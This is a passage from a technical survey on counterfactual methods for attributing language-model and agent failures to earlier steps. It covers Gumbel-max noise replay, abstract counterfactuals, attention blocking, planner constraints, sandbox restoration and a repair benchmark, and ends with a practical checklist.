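An analyst can also let the later steps change but have the policy choose them using the same random draws as in the original run. Any difference in the output then results from the changed step. This still measures a total effect, since the later steps can change, but only for that particular run.

To do this, the analyst has to describe the sampler as a fixed rule that takes in probabilities and random noise. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a rule based on the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The sampler draws one noise value g for each option and picks the option with the highest score:

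choice = the option v that maximises log p(v) + g(v)

With independent standard Gumbel noise, this rule picks each option v with probability exactly p(v), as ordinary sampling does. But here the noise is separate from the probabilities, so the analyst can reuse it.

Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and the noise values are 0.37 for A and 0.67 for B:

| Probabilities of A and B | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
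|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original run) | −0.51 + 0.37 = −0.14 | −0.92 + 0.67 = −0.25 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.37 = 0.01 | −1.20 + 0.67 = −0.53 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.37 = −0.32 | −0.69 + 0.67 = −0.02 | B |

In the second row A has become more likely, so the replay always picks it again. In the third row A has become less likely, and with this particular noise the replay picks B. Averaged over all the noise values that would have produced A in the original run, the replay keeps A with probability 0.5/0.6, or 83%, while a fresh draw would pick it 50% of the time.

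Oberst and Sontag call the general property *counterfactual stability*. If the original choice was i, the replay can switch to another option j only if j's probability has grown by a larger factor than i's. Chatzi and colleagues point out that cutting off unlikely tokens with top-p or a similar rule can break this guarantee.

For text that already exists, the noise is usually lost. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, reconstruct noise that could have produced it. At each position, the procedure is as follows:

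1. Draw a score for the observed token from the distribution that the winning score follows.
2. Draw a score for every other token, cutting off its distribution at the winning score so that no other token can win.
3. Subtract each token's log probability from its score. The remainder is its noise.

The analyst then changes the step under study and generates the rest again, adding the old noise to the new log probabilities. If the new text runs longer than the original, the analyst draws fresh noise for the extra positions. Many different noise values could have produced the original text, so the analyst should repeat the whole procedure and report how often each result occurs.

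Anyone who controls the sampler can record the noise instead. Chatzi and colleagues save the random number generator's state at each token, which takes a few integers. Reusing only the starting seed doesn't work, because the model resumes partway through the text and would apply the original run's first draws to later tokens.

In the repair variant of the example, step 3 corrects a wrong bound half of the time. The observed run wrote `range(n)`, did not repair it, and failed. Treating the name, the bound and the ending as one draw each, the two methods give:

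| Change | Failure rate with fresh later draws | This run with replayed draws |
|---|---|---|
| Name to `s` | 0.2 before and after | still fails |
| Bound to `range(n+1)` | from 0.5 to 0 | passes |
| Ending to `return total + n` | from 1 to 0 | passes |

When we replay the "no repair" draw, changing the bound turns this run from certain failure to success, so the bound gets an effect of 1 instead of 0.5. The name gets 0 even though we compare with the observed failure, a baseline that gave misleading results with ordinary resampling. Replay does not single out the bound or the missing repair as the cause, because changing either one would have made the run succeed.

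The 1 and the 0.5 are consistent. Half of the runs that write `range(n)` fail, and the other half correct the error in later steps. Switching to the better bound fixes every run that failed and doesn't change the outcome of the others, so the average improvement is 0.5. Oberst and Sontag prove in general that averaging the replayed outcomes over all the runs that could have occurred gives the same expected outcome as fresh sampling. Replay also shows how that average effect is distributed among individual runs.

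In real text, replayed continuations stay closer to the original than fresh ones do. When Chatzi and colleagues made 4,000 single-token changes to answers from each of two language models, the replayed continuations needed fewer edits to match the original. But they don't stay identical, even after a change that ought not to matter. When the researchers renamed the heroine of a short story from Lyra to Maeve, the next sentence came out the same, but the wording changed in the one after it, and Maeve later wished for her lost love to return, whereas Lyra had found a chest of gold. Ravfogel and colleagues, who replayed noise through models with edited weights, also found that small differences in tokens quickly add up to a different text.

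### A noise model that data cannot check

A serious objection to replay is that many samplers have the same probabilities and give different counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the change | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose the original run produced outcome 2. One common way to sample is to give each outcome a segment of the line from 0 to 1, as long as its probability, then draw a random number and choose the outcome whose segment contains it. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and after the change that range belongs to outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it belongs to outcome 4. A Gumbel-max sampler would stay at outcome 2 about 77% of the time and otherwise move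 to outcome 4. No amount of sampling can distinguish these three mechanisms, because each outcome has the same probability under all of them.

Stability rules out the first mechanism, which moves to outcome 3 even though outcome 3 has become less likely and outcome 2 has not. But stability is also an assumption, and Chatzi and colleagues cite work arguing that whether it is appropriate depends on the application and that it sometimes permits the kind of result it was meant to exclude.

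How much this matters depends on the claim. If a system really used a Gumbel-max sampler and stored its noise, the replay shows exactly what that system would have written. But the same language model could have written something else with a different sampler. An analyst who wants only the average effect can ignore the problem, since every mechanism gives the same average. The mechanism can then be chosen for other reasons, and *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom and Maddison, 2021) trains one to minimise the variance of the estimated effect. Shared noise could therefore also reduce the number of rollouts that an ordinary comparison needs.

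Claims about a single run depend on the choice of mechanism, but an analyst can report the range of answers that different mechanisms give. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) derive formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probability under any mechanism that fits the known probabilities. In their toy case, three outcomes had probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second occurred. In the alternative situation, only the first and third are possible, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max mechanism gives them counterfactual probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. The researchers object that the third outcome should not become more likely just because it could have happened and didn't.

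Without further assumptions, the range for the probability of each outcome in that case is 0 to 1, which is useless. Adding stability and a second condition that formalises their objection fixes the probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6. The ranges don't usually narrow to single values. With both assumptions, the average width was 0.08 in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.55 in a much noisier version. Uncertainty also compounds over successive steps, so for hundreds of sampled tokens the final range would probably be too wide to be much use.

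### When positions and meanings stop matching

Replay attaches noise to a position in the text and to a token. Both attachments can fail.

In the example, the replay worked because the new name used one draw, as the old one did. If the analyst changes `total` to a name that the model writes as two tokens, every later draw is applied one token too early in the program. The draw that selected the loop bound now selects a neighbouring symbol, and the bound effectively gets a fresh draw. Someone comparing the new program with the observed failure could then wrongly conclude that the new name fixed the bound, just as in ordinary resampling. Restarting the noise at the beginning of each line would limit the misalignment, if the analyst controls the sampler and the number of lines stays the same.

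The second failure occurs when the same token means different things in the two situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. An analyst wants to know what the agent would have done if it had met a lion instead, where option 2 is to confront the animal. Token-level replay raises the probability of the observed token, "2", so the agent's cautious choice with the bear makes it more likely to confront the lion. Replay may also lack noise values for some options. If the new situation offers four choices and the old one offered three, the original run never drew a value for the fourth. In their comparison, Pona and colleagues had to fill such gaps with zeros.

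Their alternative replays the noise behind the meaning of an action. An *abstraction* assigns each action in its context to a category, such as cautious or courageous. The method has three steps:

1. Infer the noise that would account for the observed category.
2. Use that noise in the new situation to obtain a category there.
3. Choose an action that fits the new category, giving more weight to actions that the model finds likely.

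In symbols, with s′ for the new situation and y′ for the new category, the third step draws an action a′ from

P(a′ | y′, s′) = P(y′ | s′, a′) × P(a′ | s′) / P(y′ | s′)

The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works on models whose internals are hidden. For the example program, the categories could be "repairs the bound" and "does not repair the bound", which would mean the same thing whatever the variable's name and length.

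Pona and colleagues tested the idea on 250 short biographies, using GPT2-XL and an intervention that shifts its text from male to female subjects. With token-level replay, the most probable profession after the intervention differed from the original in 40% of cases. With abstract counterfactuals, where the categories were professions, it differed in 4%. When another language model devised the categories, the rates were 38% with token-level replay and 12% with abstract counterfactuals.

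These figures show that the method keeps the category stable, as intended, but they are weak evidence that the counterfactuals are right. A method that always copied the original profession would score a perfect 0%. If the intervention does change which professions the model writes about, a low rate hides that effect. Which differences count also depends on the analyst's categories, much as it depends on the similarity threshold in counterfactual importance.

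### Later decisions and changes in the world

In an agent run, a step can affect the outcome by changing what the agents decide later or by changing the world they act in. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate these two routes. They start from an observed run, infer its noise, and define:

- the *total counterfactual effect*, which is the expected outcome if one action had been different, minus the observed outcome;
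- the *total agent-specific effect*, in which the action itself stays as it was but all later actions become those that the agents would have taken after the alternative;
- the *reverse state-specific effect*, which keeps those new later actions and measures what happens when the original action takes the place of the alternative.

They prove that

total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

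which has the same form as Pearl's identity. The subtraction is necessary because the two routes can interact. In a test with simulated robots delivering objects, adding the agent-specific effect to the ordinary, forward state-specific effect did not give the total.

The main example is a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which an AI system recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In one run the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and replaced mechanical ventilation with drugs that raise blood pressure, the estimated chance of success would have been 82%. Of those 82 percentage points, 37.4 come from the different decisions that the AI and the clinician would have made afterwards, and 44.6 come from the change in the patient's condition.

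In 600 failed treatments, the researchers found 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. They used Shapley values to divide the agent-specific part between the AI and the clinician, because the two agents' separate effects could differ from their combined effect by up to 95%. As they made the simulated clinician more trusting, the clinician's share fell, reaching zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. The method passes this check, since a clinician who never intervenes can't contribute through later decisions, but the check doesn't show how accurate the shares are at intermediate levels of trust.

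Separating the two effects is useful for judging what an agent is responsible for. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician might be responsible for foreseeing how a treatment affects the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI system will react to it. The separation is hard to do because the analyst needs a model of how the environment responds, including its random draws, and an assumption about the noise that data can't test.

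Both parts also depend on a mixed run, in which agents carry out decisions they would have made in a different situation. In the simulator this is unusual but possible, because any patient can receive any treatment. For a customer-support agent it can be impossible, because the agent can't refund an order it never looked up. The problem is worse with a program, because the text is the environment that each step changes. For the variable name, both parts depend on the crash in the fourth row of the earlier table, where `total = 0` is followed by later steps that use `s`. Neither part is meaningful, even though each comes to −1 and the total is therefore 0, as it should be.

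### Blocking access to a step or scoring the existing text

The remaining approach leaves the later steps as the policy wrote them and measures how strongly the model's predictions for those steps depend on an earlier step, so the analyst doesn't have to generate anything.

Bogdan and colleagues measure a sentence's direct effect by intervening on attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. They block all attention to one sentence, in every layer, and compare the predicted token probabilities at each later position with those the model gives without the block. Averaging the differences over each later sentence gives a map of which sentences depend directly on which. The text stays fixed, so the map excludes effects that pass through the wording of an intermediate sentence.

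They state that the method assumes that token probabilities reflect what a sentence means and that blocking attention does not push the model into abnormal behaviour. The second assumption may not hold, because the later text may refer to a sentence the model can no longer see. They therefore compared their attention-blocking map with one from resampling, which measures how much more often a later sentence turns up, in similar words, when the earlier sentence stays in place. The two maps correlated positively in 19 of 20 solutions, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40).

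Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and measures total effects. That is a fair reading, and the higher correlation for nearby sentences supports it, since indirect effects have less text to pass through. But a correlation of 0.20 would also be unsurprising if blocking attention disturbed the model, and it is too low to use either map in place of the other.

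Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete the step from the text instead. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt and the output into units, removes one at a time, and has the model score the rest without generating anything new. For each later unit t, it records the average log probability of the unit's tokens and fits a linear model:

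average log probability of unit t ≈ γₜ + Σ βᵤₜ × (1 if unit u is present, otherwise 0)

The sum runs over all earlier units u, including those in the prompt, and γₜ is a constant. A large positive βᵤₜ means that unit u made the text of unit t much more likely. If units are deleted only one at a time and large coefficients are not penalized, βᵤₜ is the drop in the log probability of unit t when u is missing. A version that also deletes pairs of units takes twice as much computation and did slightly better in most tests.

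Scoring takes little compute because it needs only about one pass over the existing text per unit. For an average solution in Bogdan and colleagues' study, the model would read about 600,000 tokens, while 100 rollouts per sentence would generate roughly 30 million.

Wei and colleagues evaluated AttriCoT with four reasoning models on five sets of problems. For each unit, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, choosing those that a method ranked highest, and measured how far the unit's log probability fell. On grade-school mathematics, AttriCoT's rankings caused drops 3% to 19% larger than those from the stronger of two versions of attention blocking. Asking language models to rank the units did much worse. On logic puzzles, AttriCoT and attention blocking were nearly tied, with attention blocking slightly ahead for one model.

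This test favours AttriCoT because it deletes units and measures log probability, as AttriCoT does to compute its scores. It shows that the effects of single deletions predict the effects of larger ones reasonably well, but not what the model would have written without the deleted unit. A chain with a sentence missing may be text that the model would not have produced, so AttriCoT relies on the model's probabilities remaining meaningful there. This is often plausible for reasoning text, which tolerates deletion well, but in code a missing definition makes everything after it improbable.

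Neither of these methods measures the outcome, so they can't find a bug on their own. In the original version of the example, swapping the name in step 1 lowers the probability of the existing step 3 from 1 to 0, while swapping the bound in step 2 leaves it at 1. The methods therefore rate the harmless name as decisive for the later text and the faulty line as having no influence on it. These results correctly show which lines the policy's choice of step 3 depended on, which would help someone rename the variable safely.

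## Plans and agent runs: restoring the situation before choosing again

Returning to an earlier point in a generated program only requires cutting the text, but a step in an agent run may have changed something outside the transcript. If an agent has issued a refund, deleting that action from the transcript does not bring the money back. The prefix of such a run includes everything that later steps can depend on, such as files, database records, tool results and the position in a stream of random numbers. All of it has to be restored for a continuation to be valid.

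### Forbidding or forcing an action in a classical plan

Restoring the situation is easiest in classical planning, where the world exists only as a description. A planner is a program that takes an initial state, a goal and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. An analyst can change the description and run the planner again without side effects.

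Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, built a procedure for this around the questions people ask. Their 15 participants asked 168 questions about plans, and about 90% compared the plan with an alternative. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan used a certain action at all. The procedure is as follows:

1. The user asks a question, such as why the plan includes action A.
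2. The system turns it into a constraint, such as "the plan must not contain A".
3. It writes the constraint into a new planning model.
4. The original planner solves the new model.
5. The system checks the new plan against the original model and shows the two plans side by side with their costs.

In step 3, the system forbids an action by adding a fact that is true at the start and required by the goal, and making the action delete that fact. It forces an action by adding to the goal a fact that only that action can make true.

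In their example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, must move one pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Only one robot fits at each shelf. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can unload there, and it can't do so while carrying a pallet. In the original plan, which takes 20.003 time units, Tom sets up both shelves and Jerry delivers both pallets. After setting up shelf 1, Tom drives on to shelf 2 for no obvious reason.

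When the user forbids that move, the planner returns a plan that takes 23.502 time units. Tom now delivers the second pallet, because Jerry can't reach shelf 1 while Tom is there. The odd move had cleared the way for Jerry. Replanning shows that the robots can do without it, though the new plan takes 3.5 time units longer. Deleting the move from the original plan would have left Jerry blocked and made the move look indispensable.

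The user can also replace an action while keeping every step before it, which is the closest match to resampling. The system runs the original plan up to the chosen point, applies the alternative, and uses the resulting state as a new starting point. It also carries over unfinished actions, so a robot halfway between two shelves still arrives on time. In one test, Tom loads the pallet at shelf 6 instead of setting up the shelf. No plan can then reach the goal, because both robots are holding pallets and neither can prepare a place to put them down.

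A planner may also include a forced action without making any use of it. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) used an earlier version of the warehouse and made Tom pick up the pallet one step later, after preparing the shelf. The planner had Tom put the pallet straight back down and then carried on much as before, giving a plan cost of 23.504. The user had to ask a second question, requiring Tom to unload the pallet at its destination, before the planner produced a plan in which Tom delivers it, with a plan cost of 21.505.

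Krarup and colleagues tried to prevent such empty compliance by requiring the forced action to contribute to a goal through a chain of effects. They then asked for a plan in which Tom sets up shelf 4, which no delivery needs. The basic method had produced a harmless detour costing 23.004. Under the stricter rule, the plan cost 29.003, and Tom unloaded a pallet at shelf 4 only to pick it up again. An analyst who forces an action should therefore read the new plan as well as its cost.

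### A best plan and a distribution of plans

If the planner always finds the best plan, the cost of forbidding action a is

(lowest cost of any plan without a) − (lowest cost of any plan)

This is a fact about the problem, whereas a resampled ablation measures how well one policy tends to perform. Suppose a robot has two equally short routes, but a policy that can't use the first finds the second only 10% of the time. A perfect planner would do just as well with the first route forbidden, but this policy would lose most of its successes.

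Both methods rewrite everything after the change. A planner given a general constraint may also rewrite the steps before the change, so the comparison is between whole plans. Keeping the earlier steps fixed avoids this, but Krarup and colleagues point out that those steps were planned to support different later ones and may now be inefficient.

Real planners also fall short of the best plan. A constraint can only remove options, so it cannot improve the best possible cost. Yet in tests on three competition domains, many constraints on the harder problems led to better plans. In one crate-stacking problem, replacing an action shortened a plan of 256 time units by 85. The planner also failed to solve 86 of 840 constrained problems in the time allowed. A cost difference therefore partly reflects how the search happened to go, and a single pair of plans is not enough to estimate how much.

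*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends the replanning procedure to systems that mix discrete actions with continuous change. A planner's failure to find a plan does not prove that none exists, so Sarwar adds a separate analysis that can prove there is no plan within a fixed bound.

Language models are harder to constrain. In the web-agent test from *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, the agent named a nonexistent element in 38% of cases when its chosen action was removed from the list of options. When the chosen element also appeared elsewhere in the agent's history, altering the list did not change the choice. Leaving the prompt alone and rejecting the unwanted action after sampling is safer. Li and colleagues do this in their training method for coding agents, and they skip steps where the policy is nearly certain so that they never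 force an action it would rarely take.

### What a restored state has to guarantee

Li and colleagues call a sandbox *forkable* if any fixed sequence of actions has the same distribution of results from a restored copy as from the original state. This requirement is often met. *TrajEvolve* (2026), another training method, uses simulated household and shopping tasks in which the past actions fully determine the state, so repeating them rebuilds it. Real software is less predictable, so Li and colleagues reran each candidate coding task three times and kept the 3,472 that behaved deterministically. Replay also raised the compute needed for training from 188 to 321 GPU-hours for the same number of original runs.

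Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, want causal claims to require such checks. Many explanations of agent failures come from a person or a model reading a finished transcript and naming a cause, but reading a transcript isn't enough to separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should restore the state at that point, change only the suspected part, and let the same agent continue.

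Changing only the history can make it inconsistent with the agent's environment. Suppose an agent saved the wrong version of a file. If the analyst corrects the transcript but not the disk, the agent reads that it saved the right version and then finds the wrong one. Such an edit is meant to measure the direct effect of what the agent sees. To measure the total effect of the error, the analyst has to go back to before it happened or correct the file as well.

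They also ask for a *replay certificate*, the measured rate at which continuations from the restored state agree with a reference run under a fixed test policy. What counts as agreement depends on the claim. If an analyst wants to know how a particular run would have gone with the same random draws, the continuations must match exactly. If the claim is about averages, as in ordinary resampled ablation, the outcomes only need to have the same distribution, within a margin set in advance.

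Few studies of agent failures restore a working intermediate state and continue the same agent from it. Two language models checked 41 papers on agent failures, and each found no more than three that did this. The count is rough, because the models read short summaries of papers from the researchers' own reading list. Methods that do re-execute runs, including Shah's *Causal Agent Replay*, report no measured certificate.

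### Identical snapshots that do not replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how a restoration can fail unnoticed. They took snapshots of 24 states in AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, and continued from each with a fixed script of correct actions. Tool calls failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other, and the script retried them. The table gives the number of states, out of 24, in which the continuations differed:

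| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same random seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies, compared with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored copy | 9 | 20 |
| Live run and a restored copy, with the random stream also restored | 0 | 0 |

The copies were byte-identical to the saved snapshots and agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they were wrong in 9 and 20 of them. The snapshots did not record the program's position in its stream of random numbers, so each copy started at the beginning of the stream while the live run was already partway through it. The copies matched the live run about as often as unrelated random draws would have. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the fault.

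The test involved no language model, and the script's retries kept the final grade from changing in any condition. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences affect a real agent's decisions.

Losing the position in the random stream need not matter for averages, because fresh draws follow the same distribution as the original ones. Giving every copy the same seed is riskier. If an analyst runs 100 rollouts that way and the first tool call fails by chance in one, it fails in all of them. All 100 rollouts then reflect the same chance failure, and their standard error doesn't account for it. Each rollout should get its own seed unless the aim is to replay one particular run.

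### Scoring a proposed repair

*ReplayRCA* uses restoration to test whether one model can repair another's failure. Its agents work in a simulated retailer's back office, where they refund customers, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock. After a failed run, a diagnosing model reads the whole transcript and proposes a replacement for the action at one step. The benchmark re-executes the recorded actions up to that step and checks that every result matches the original byte for byte. It then carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue from there five times.

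A good result could be luck, since some agents succeed on a second try without help. The benchmark therefore runs a placebo, which repeats the agent's own action at the same step and also continues five times. The score, called *causal repair*, is

(success rate after the replacement) − (success rate after the original action)

The placebo, restarting at a random step with the original action in place, succeeded 27.7% of the time. An uncorrected score would wrongly count those successes as evidence for the diagnosis. The rate is surprisingly high because the benchmark included only failed runs that rarely recovered when restarted at their first irreversible action, with an average success rate of 3.5%. However, selecting runs for a low measured rate makes the 3.5% figure too low, and an earlier restart lets the agent redo more of the run.

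Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the highest score, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. The Claude models also ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and raising it increased Haiku's score by 15.2 points. Five of the failed runs were not repaired by any model in any continuation.

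On some older benchmarks, always blaming the last step matches the official label 67% to 96% of the time. But making OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol intervene at the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1.

In a second test, supervisors watched runs in progress and could replace one irreversible action without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 30.6 points on the same 62 failures, 14.5 fewer than when it had read the finished transcripts. The other three models that did both tests showed no significant difference between them. Sol mostly used its one intervention early, to make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

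These results come from one simulated environment, and 41 of the 62 failures come from one small agent. Individual diagnoses are also unstable. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed every failure twice and chose the same step both times for only 74% of them.

### A chosen repair and a redraw

Replacing a step with a better action is a different experiment from letting the policy choose again. One failure in *ReplayRCA* happens to contain data for both. An agent calculated compensation for late deliveries, issued the refunds and sent the customer an email, but the email was missing required content. The models proposed these repairs, among others:

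| Step | Replacement | Success after replacement | Success after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up an order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 43 | Send a complete email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |

The placebo at step 42 keeps the agent's own refund and lets it choose everything afterwards, so it redraws the email at step 43. The agent succeeded in three of five runs with the email redrawn and in one of five with the original email kept. The email's advantage for success is therefore 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, while the chosen repair raises the success rate by 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. With only five rollouts in each set, the advantage has a standard error of about 0.28, so these numbers are only an illustration.

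They answer separate questions. The repair shows that a better email would have rescued the run. The redraw suggests that this agent often writes an adequate email anyway, so the failure may have been partly bad luck. The two gains are related as follows:

redraw gain = V(s) − Q(s, a)

best repair gain = max over b of Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)

V(s) is an average of the Q-values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A redraw gain is therefore never larger than the best repair gain, though it can be far smaller. For example, if an agent never checks the annual limit on compensation, redrawing its refund gains nothing, but correcting the refund may fix the run completely.

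A successful repair doesn't show where a failure began. *ReplayRCA* gives the example of an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could fix the run. Across all the diagnoses, replacements that made the agent read something gained 41.1 points on average, and those that redid the faulty operation gained 46.5.

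A model that has read the whole run can also use hindsight, choosing a replacement action based on facts the agent had not yet seen. *ReplayRCA* limits this by allowing a single action and by removing or shortening free text, so that a diagnosis can't include hidden instructions. *ToolAnchor* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, is stricter because the replacement may rely only on information already in the agent's history. That rule suits an analyst who wants to know whether the agent could have done better with the information it had.

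### A checklist for re-running an agent

- List the actions that can't be undone, such as payments, emails and deletions, and make sure that every rollout carries them out on an isolated copy.
- Take earlier results from the log where possible. *AgentRewind* (2026), a recovery system for agents, restores the environment and the agent's context to a checkpoint and reads earlier model outputs and tool results from its records, so it repeats no calls. If re-execution is the only way to rebuild the state, compare every result with the recorded one.
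- Compare the restored state with the live run or with a separately rebuilt one. Matching lists of past actions don't prove that the states match. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, the system kept using old data in memory and gave no error until they reset it.
- Save what the visible files leave out, including random streams, clocks and open connections.
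- Don't assume that a hosted model will replay exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of four comparable calls reproduced its output, while a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34. The hosted sample is tiny, but exact replay clearly needs testing on the service in use. For averages, draw fresh rollouts for both sets at about the same time, because providers update their models.
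- Reuse a recorded tool result only when both the call and the state behind it are the same. Matches run out quickly: in the same hosted test, 52 of 56 model calls had left the path of the original run.
- If a tool must be simulated, check the simulator on calls with known results, and report simulated outcomes separately from executed ones. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train a model to predict how an observed run would have changed under another action with the same environmental randomness. This is easier than predicting a whole new run when the environment is harder to predict than the effect of the action. They use it to train agents, and an explanation based on it would inherit the model's errors.
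- Count the restorations that failed. If some steps are impossible to restore, the remaining ones may not be typical of the run.
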